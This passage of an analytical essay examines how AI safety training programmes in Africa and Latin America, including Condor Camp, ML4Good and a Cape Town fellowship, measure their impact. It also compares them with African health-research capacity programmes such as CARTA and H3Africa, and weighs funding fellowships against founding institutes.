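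Programmes can report completions, papers and placements within a year, so funding appeals rely on them. The certificates in East Africa and the placements in Buenos Aires are examples. Few safety groups in these regions are old enough to be judged on results that take longer. NAAMII has lasted eight years, but as a general AI institute rather than a safety group.

Some programmes also estimate what it costs to produce one new researcher. AI Safety Camp, an international training programme, commissioned an estimate from Arb Research, and *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* reports a preliminary figure of $12,000–30,000. The figure helps donors compare programmes only if the camp caused the people counted to become researchers.

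### Separating selection from training

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Job placement rates alone don't measure this effect, because people who win highly competitive places tend to do well wherever they go. Suppose eight of the ten Cape Town fellows, who were chosen from about 1,000 applicants, have safety jobs two years later. If eight of them would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship added nothing to their job prospects, but its report would show the same placement rate.

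Asking participants doesn't establish what difference a programme made, because they can't observe what they would have done without it. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents accounts from 12 of the more than 200 fellows ERA has supported. One of the 12 credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact" and may be right, but these accounts don't show what happened to the other fellows.

A lottery would give a much better estimate of a programme's effect. The programme would reject applicants it considers unsuitable, draw names from the rest, and follow both the winners and the losers for several years. Since only luck would separate the two groups, a large difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. Some losers would join other fellowships, but the comparison would still be valid because a funder wants to know what the programme adds when those alternatives exist.

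ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps in several regions, is large enough to try this. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there at the time, told Gaspar in an interview that a typical round draws 130–150 applicants, of whom about 40 are interviewed and about 20 get a place. The interviewers care most about motivation and future plans. This is sensible for a bootcamp, but it means that ML4Good picks people who were already likely to enter the field.

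Suppose 40% of people who attend a bootcamp are working on AI safety two years later, compared with 20% of similar people who don't attend. A study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If ML4Good interviewed 40 people for each bootcamp and chose all 20 participants by lot, four bootcamps would be enough. If it gave ten places to the strongest candidates and chose the other ten participants by lot from the remaining 30, it would need about seven bootcamps. Oliveira said that ML4Good was running 12 that year.

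At its present size, the Cape Town fellowship would take eight years to reach 80 fellows. A small programme could pool its results with those of other programmes, or at least compare its fellows with the finalists it narrowly rejected. The second option gives weaker evidence, because the organisers admitted the applicants they thought were better, but following up with the finalists takes only a few emails a year.

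### Condor Camp's survey in South Africa

Condor Camp began as a residential programme for Brazilian students and held a week-long camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. The organisers surveyed participants before and after the camp, asking among other things what stood in the way of a career in AI safety, and published the results in Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*. The last column of the table is a recalculation, explained below.

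| Perceived barrier | Before | After, as published | After, if only 18 people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 (60%) | 8 (32%) | 44% |
| Lack of contacts | 11 (44%) | 9 (36%) | 50% |
| Unclear career path | 11 (44%) | 8 (32%) | 44% |
| Lack of funding | 5 (20%) | 10 (40%) | 56% |

The published percentages are based on 25 respondents both before and after the camp, one more than the number of participants. But on another question after the camp, seven people were 38.89% of respondents, so only 18 answered. That question asked for a comparison with similar programmes, and some people may have skipped it because they had never attended one. If only 18 people also answered the question about barriers after the camp, worry about knowledge fell by less than the published percentages suggest, worry about contacts rose, and uncertainty about careers didn't change.

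Participants rated the camp 4.71 out of 5, but the survey had no comparison group, and people who have just spent a free week with the organisers may want to please them. The rise in worry about funding is more believable, since participants wouldn't report it out of politeness. They had probably learned how few paid posts exist. The organisers had budgeted $8,000 for projects after the camp, but their list of spending includes no such grants.

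Participants' later actions are better evidence than their feelings. Eight participants, a third of the total, applied for entry-level programmes. All eight passed the initial screening, and two advanced to later stages. Six were building local AI safety groups, and participants founded the first such groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two took part in evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group.

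The organisers put the total cost at $61,004, although the items they list add up to about $66,400. Either way, the camp cost roughly $2,500–2,800 per participant. To match AI Safety Camp's estimated cost per new researcher, it would have to produce two to five of them. The two people who worked on evaluations would just about meet the lower figure, if they wouldn't have found the work without Condor and if they stay in research.

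Condor followed participants in its earlier camps for longer. It surveyed one group after six months and another after twelve, and 70% replied. Of these, 76% agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety. The share would be 53% if everyone who didn't reply would have disagreed. Condor reported that 23% of its earlier participants had engaged in safety research and that 4% held safety positions, counting part-time fellowships. Two students wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at their university in Rio de Janeiro, which may reach people who never attended a camp.

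In the latest of those groups, 82% thought they were unlikely to have achieved similar outcomes without Condor. But the camp looked for exceptional students. FGV's *Condor Camp* reports that seven of the 17 Brazilian places at the third camp went to students from a single school of applied mathematics. Such students have other options, and some would probably have found the field on their own.

### Why two programmes stopped

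Neither Condor Camp nor the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City seems to have published a reason for closing. Not long before it closed, Condor received grants of $301,197 in June 2023 (Longterm Wiki, *Condor Camp*) and another $652,465 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2024). A sudden loss of money is not the obvious explanation, though the grants may have run out without being renewed.

Condor's team was changing, though some members stayed in related work. One organiser, Carolina, left to pursue other projects before the South African camp, so local collaborators took on more of the operations. Araujo, a co-founder, became a research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and described his remaining role at Condor as advisory. Arruda, who worked on Condor's community strategy, also co-coordinates the effective altruism movement in Brazil.

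Less is known about Mexico. The fellowship ran for eight weeks in early 2024 at the university ITAM. Open Philanthropy recommended $390,155 to Angela Aristizábal for a research programme there on catastrophic risks from AI, a description that fits the fellowship. While it was running, the organisers planned to keep their office for future rounds and offered to share it with other groups. They later withdrew the offer because their plans were "changing quickly", according to an update to *Coworking space in Mexico City*. They have given no fuller public explanation. AI Safety México's hackathon hubs in 2026 show that there was still interest in the country, but it may not have come from the fellowship.

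These three grants total about $1.34 million, so the rough estimate of $800,000 for all of Coefficient Giving's support in Latin America is too low. This makes a lack of grants a less likely explanation for the region's shortage of lasting institutions. Most of this money paid for camps and fellowships, which can end when a few organisers take other jobs.

Programmes are difficult to restart. When grants resumed after the collapse of FTX, some organisers in poorer countries had already moved on or no longer wanted such an unstable job. When AI Safety Camp was running out of money, its organisers also warned that restarting would be difficult, though they found enough to hold another round. A programme that closes could help its successors by spending a day writing down why it closed.

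### Ten years of health research and university centres

African health research has had much larger programmes, and some have run long enough to show what remains when donors leave.

| Programme | Size | Results | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARTA, doctorates in health, from 2008 | Nine universities and four research institutes in Africa | 145 doctorates by July 2023 | 78 more fellows were still in training |
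| H3Africa, human genetics, about ten years | $176 million, 30 countries | Over 700 papers | Many studies stopped following their participants |
| MEPI, medical schools, 2010–2015 | $130 million, 13 schools in 12 countries | More students, new schools and research offices | Its leaders founded a successor network |
| World Bank centres of excellence, over ten years | Centres at universities across Africa | About 77,000 students and 9,000 articles | Some support themselves and others don't |

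The Consortium for Advanced Research Training in Africa (CARTA) is the programme closest to what safety founders need, because it produces future supervisors. Its doctoral students are already on the staff of African universities. According to *Transformed through the CARTA experience*, they attend four month-long seminars together, each at a different university, while CARTA trains librarians, administrators and supervisors at the universities. After the doctorate, fellows can apply for grants to help them return to their universities as researchers, according to *Experiences of doctoral students enrolled in a research fellowship program*.

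*Resilience of research capacity strengthening initiatives in Africa during crises* reports that CARTA supported 245 fellows between 2011 and 2020, and that its fellows and graduates published 1,652 articles. By July 2023, 223 fellows had graduated or were still in training. If both counts use the same definitions, at least 22 fellows, or about 9%, had dropped out, which is low for doctoral students over more than a decade.

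Still, these numbers have the same weakness as Condor's. *Increasing collaborative research output between early-career health researchers in Africa* (Uwizeye, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) analysed co-authorship in 806 of the fellows' publications. It had no comparison group of similar lecturers who did their doctorates without CARTA, so it describes the fellows' collaborations but cannot prove that CARTA caused them.

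The US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust funded H3Africa, which supported over 50 projects, many of which followed large groups of people over time. *Bridging the genomic data gap in Africa* gives the programme's cost. When the main funding ended, some projects found new money, but many will no longer collect data from the same people, according to *The Value Proposition of Coordinated Population Cohorts Across Africa*. The programme had at least arranged for a European archive to store its data and for an African foundation to host the committee that decides who may use them. Those arrangements cost little compared with the research, and a safety group could make similar ones for its test suites.

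Training people was not enough. Hundreds of Africans learned genetics in well-equipped foreign laboratories, but *Bridging the genomic data gap in Africa* reports that those who returned found few posts or machines that let them use their skills. CARTA's fellows avoid part of this problem because they already have university jobs.

The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI), funded by the American government, spread from 13 medical schools to more than 60. *The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI)* credits it with prompting the creation of ten new schools and doubling the student intake at some existing ones. *Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI) in Zimbabwe* reports that five years was too short to finish reforming the curriculum there, but that the programme left the university with a department for teaching health educators and a research support centre.

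The African scientists who led the projects also started a network, AFREhealth, to continue the work. Sewankambo and Donkor (2018), both members of its council, acknowledged in *Linkage of the Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI)* that it still had to prove its value and find a way to sustain itself.

The figures for students and articles at the World Bank's centres come from a World Bank presentation (2025), which also counts about $171 million in revenue that the centres generated. Payment partly depended on results. In eastern and southern Africa, a centre received $1 for every $1 it raised nationally and $2 for every $1 it raised abroad or elsewhere in the region (World Bank, *Investing in Excellence in Higher Education for Development*, 2020). The rule was meant to prepare centres for the end of the project, and they had raised $21 million by December 2020, while the project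 was still running. But paying double for foreign money also encourages a centre to replace one foreign donor with another.

Some centres no longer need project funding and earn money for their universities, while others are still trying to reach that point, according to the Association of African Universities. The World Bank's *Western Africa* (2021), the completion report on the earliest centres, rated the outcome satisfactory and called strong ownership by the host university essential. Yet the Association's *Championing Sustainability and Institutional Transformation in African Universities* reports that vice-chancellors were still discussing how to sustain the centres without donors at the programme's tenth anniversary in April 2025.

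Core funding doesn't guarantee survival either. The INDEPTH Network, based in Accra, connects research sites that track the health of whole communities. It had core support from the Hewlett Foundation, the Swedish aid agency Sida and Wellcome, according to INDEPTH Network's *Funders*. Even so, *INDEPTH Stakeholders meeting summary* (2024) records that the network's acting director was working to recover from the loss of crucial data and infrastructure in January 2024. Its member sites could carry on because they had their own staff and hosts.

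The parts of each programme that lasted best had an employer other than the donor, which is another reason to place safety researchers in universities and existing institutes. But safety founders can't expect the same method to produce the same results. H3Africa alone cost about 130 times as much as the three grants for Condor and the Mexican programme. Medical schools also have a steady supply of students, and governments need doctors, whereas few ministries yet feel they need someone who can test an AI model.

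### Whether institutions are too slow

CARTA's timetable is a serious problem for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. Its founders started in 2008 and enrolled their first students in 2011. Fellows took an average of four years and two months to finish, according to *Gender responsive multidisciplinary doctoral training program*, so a typical student in the first group graduated about seven years after the founding. At the same pace, a safety consortium started in 2027 would produce its first PhD graduates around 2034. If the decisions that matter most happen before 2030, those graduates will arrive too late, and the money would do more good paying people who can already do the research.

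Some programmes have changed their plans for this reason. ML4Good began recruiting professionals as well as students because, Oliveira said, its board wanted people who could contribute right away instead of going through several fellowships first. This may favour countries with many experienced engineers and lawyers, such as India and Brazil, over those where most applicants are undergraduates.

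Kidd of MATS also believes there is only a "narrow window" to prepare for transformative AI, but concludes that the field should train people and build institutions now. Skills can be useful before an institution is complete, and for purposes its founders didn't plan. When COVID-19 arrived, African genomics laboratories switched to diagnostic testing and tracking the virus, according to *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data*. There would not have been time to train all those technicians after the outbreak began. The pandemic also exposed how inadequate the continent's equipment was, so although the slow work of building capacity had been useful, there had been too little of it.

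The same reasoning applies to governments. An official who can read an evaluation critically is useful when a ministry buys a chatbot next year, and would be more useful in an emergency. If AI develops more slowly than expected, that official can train others. This is a good argument for teaching people and putting a few of them in public jobs early, but a weaker one for spending three years on a charter, a building and a board before anyone does any research.

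Suppose a funder has enough money for five years and can pay for either fellowships or a new institute. The fellowships would produce ten researcher-years of work a year and then stop. The institute would produce two in its first year, rising by two a year to ten in its fifth, and would continue at ten if it found new money. Over the five years, the fellowships would produce 50 researcher-years and the institute 30, so the choice depends on how long the institute could continue afterwards. These numbers are invented, and they ignore what fellows do after their fellowships.

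| How long the work matters | Fellowships | Institute that survives | Institute with a one-in-three chance of surviving past year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Ten years | 50 | 80 | about 47 |

If the institute is sure to survive, it is the better choice for a funder who puts the chance of the longer period above about 38%. If it has only a one-in-three chance of surviving, the fellowships are better over either period, so the funder's forecast about AI makes no difference. A group that depends on a single funder and must renew every year has roughly that chance of lasting five years. A founder who wants to justify an institute should therefore worry at least as much about who will pay in year six as about when advanced AI will arrive, and should hire someone who can do useful research in year one.
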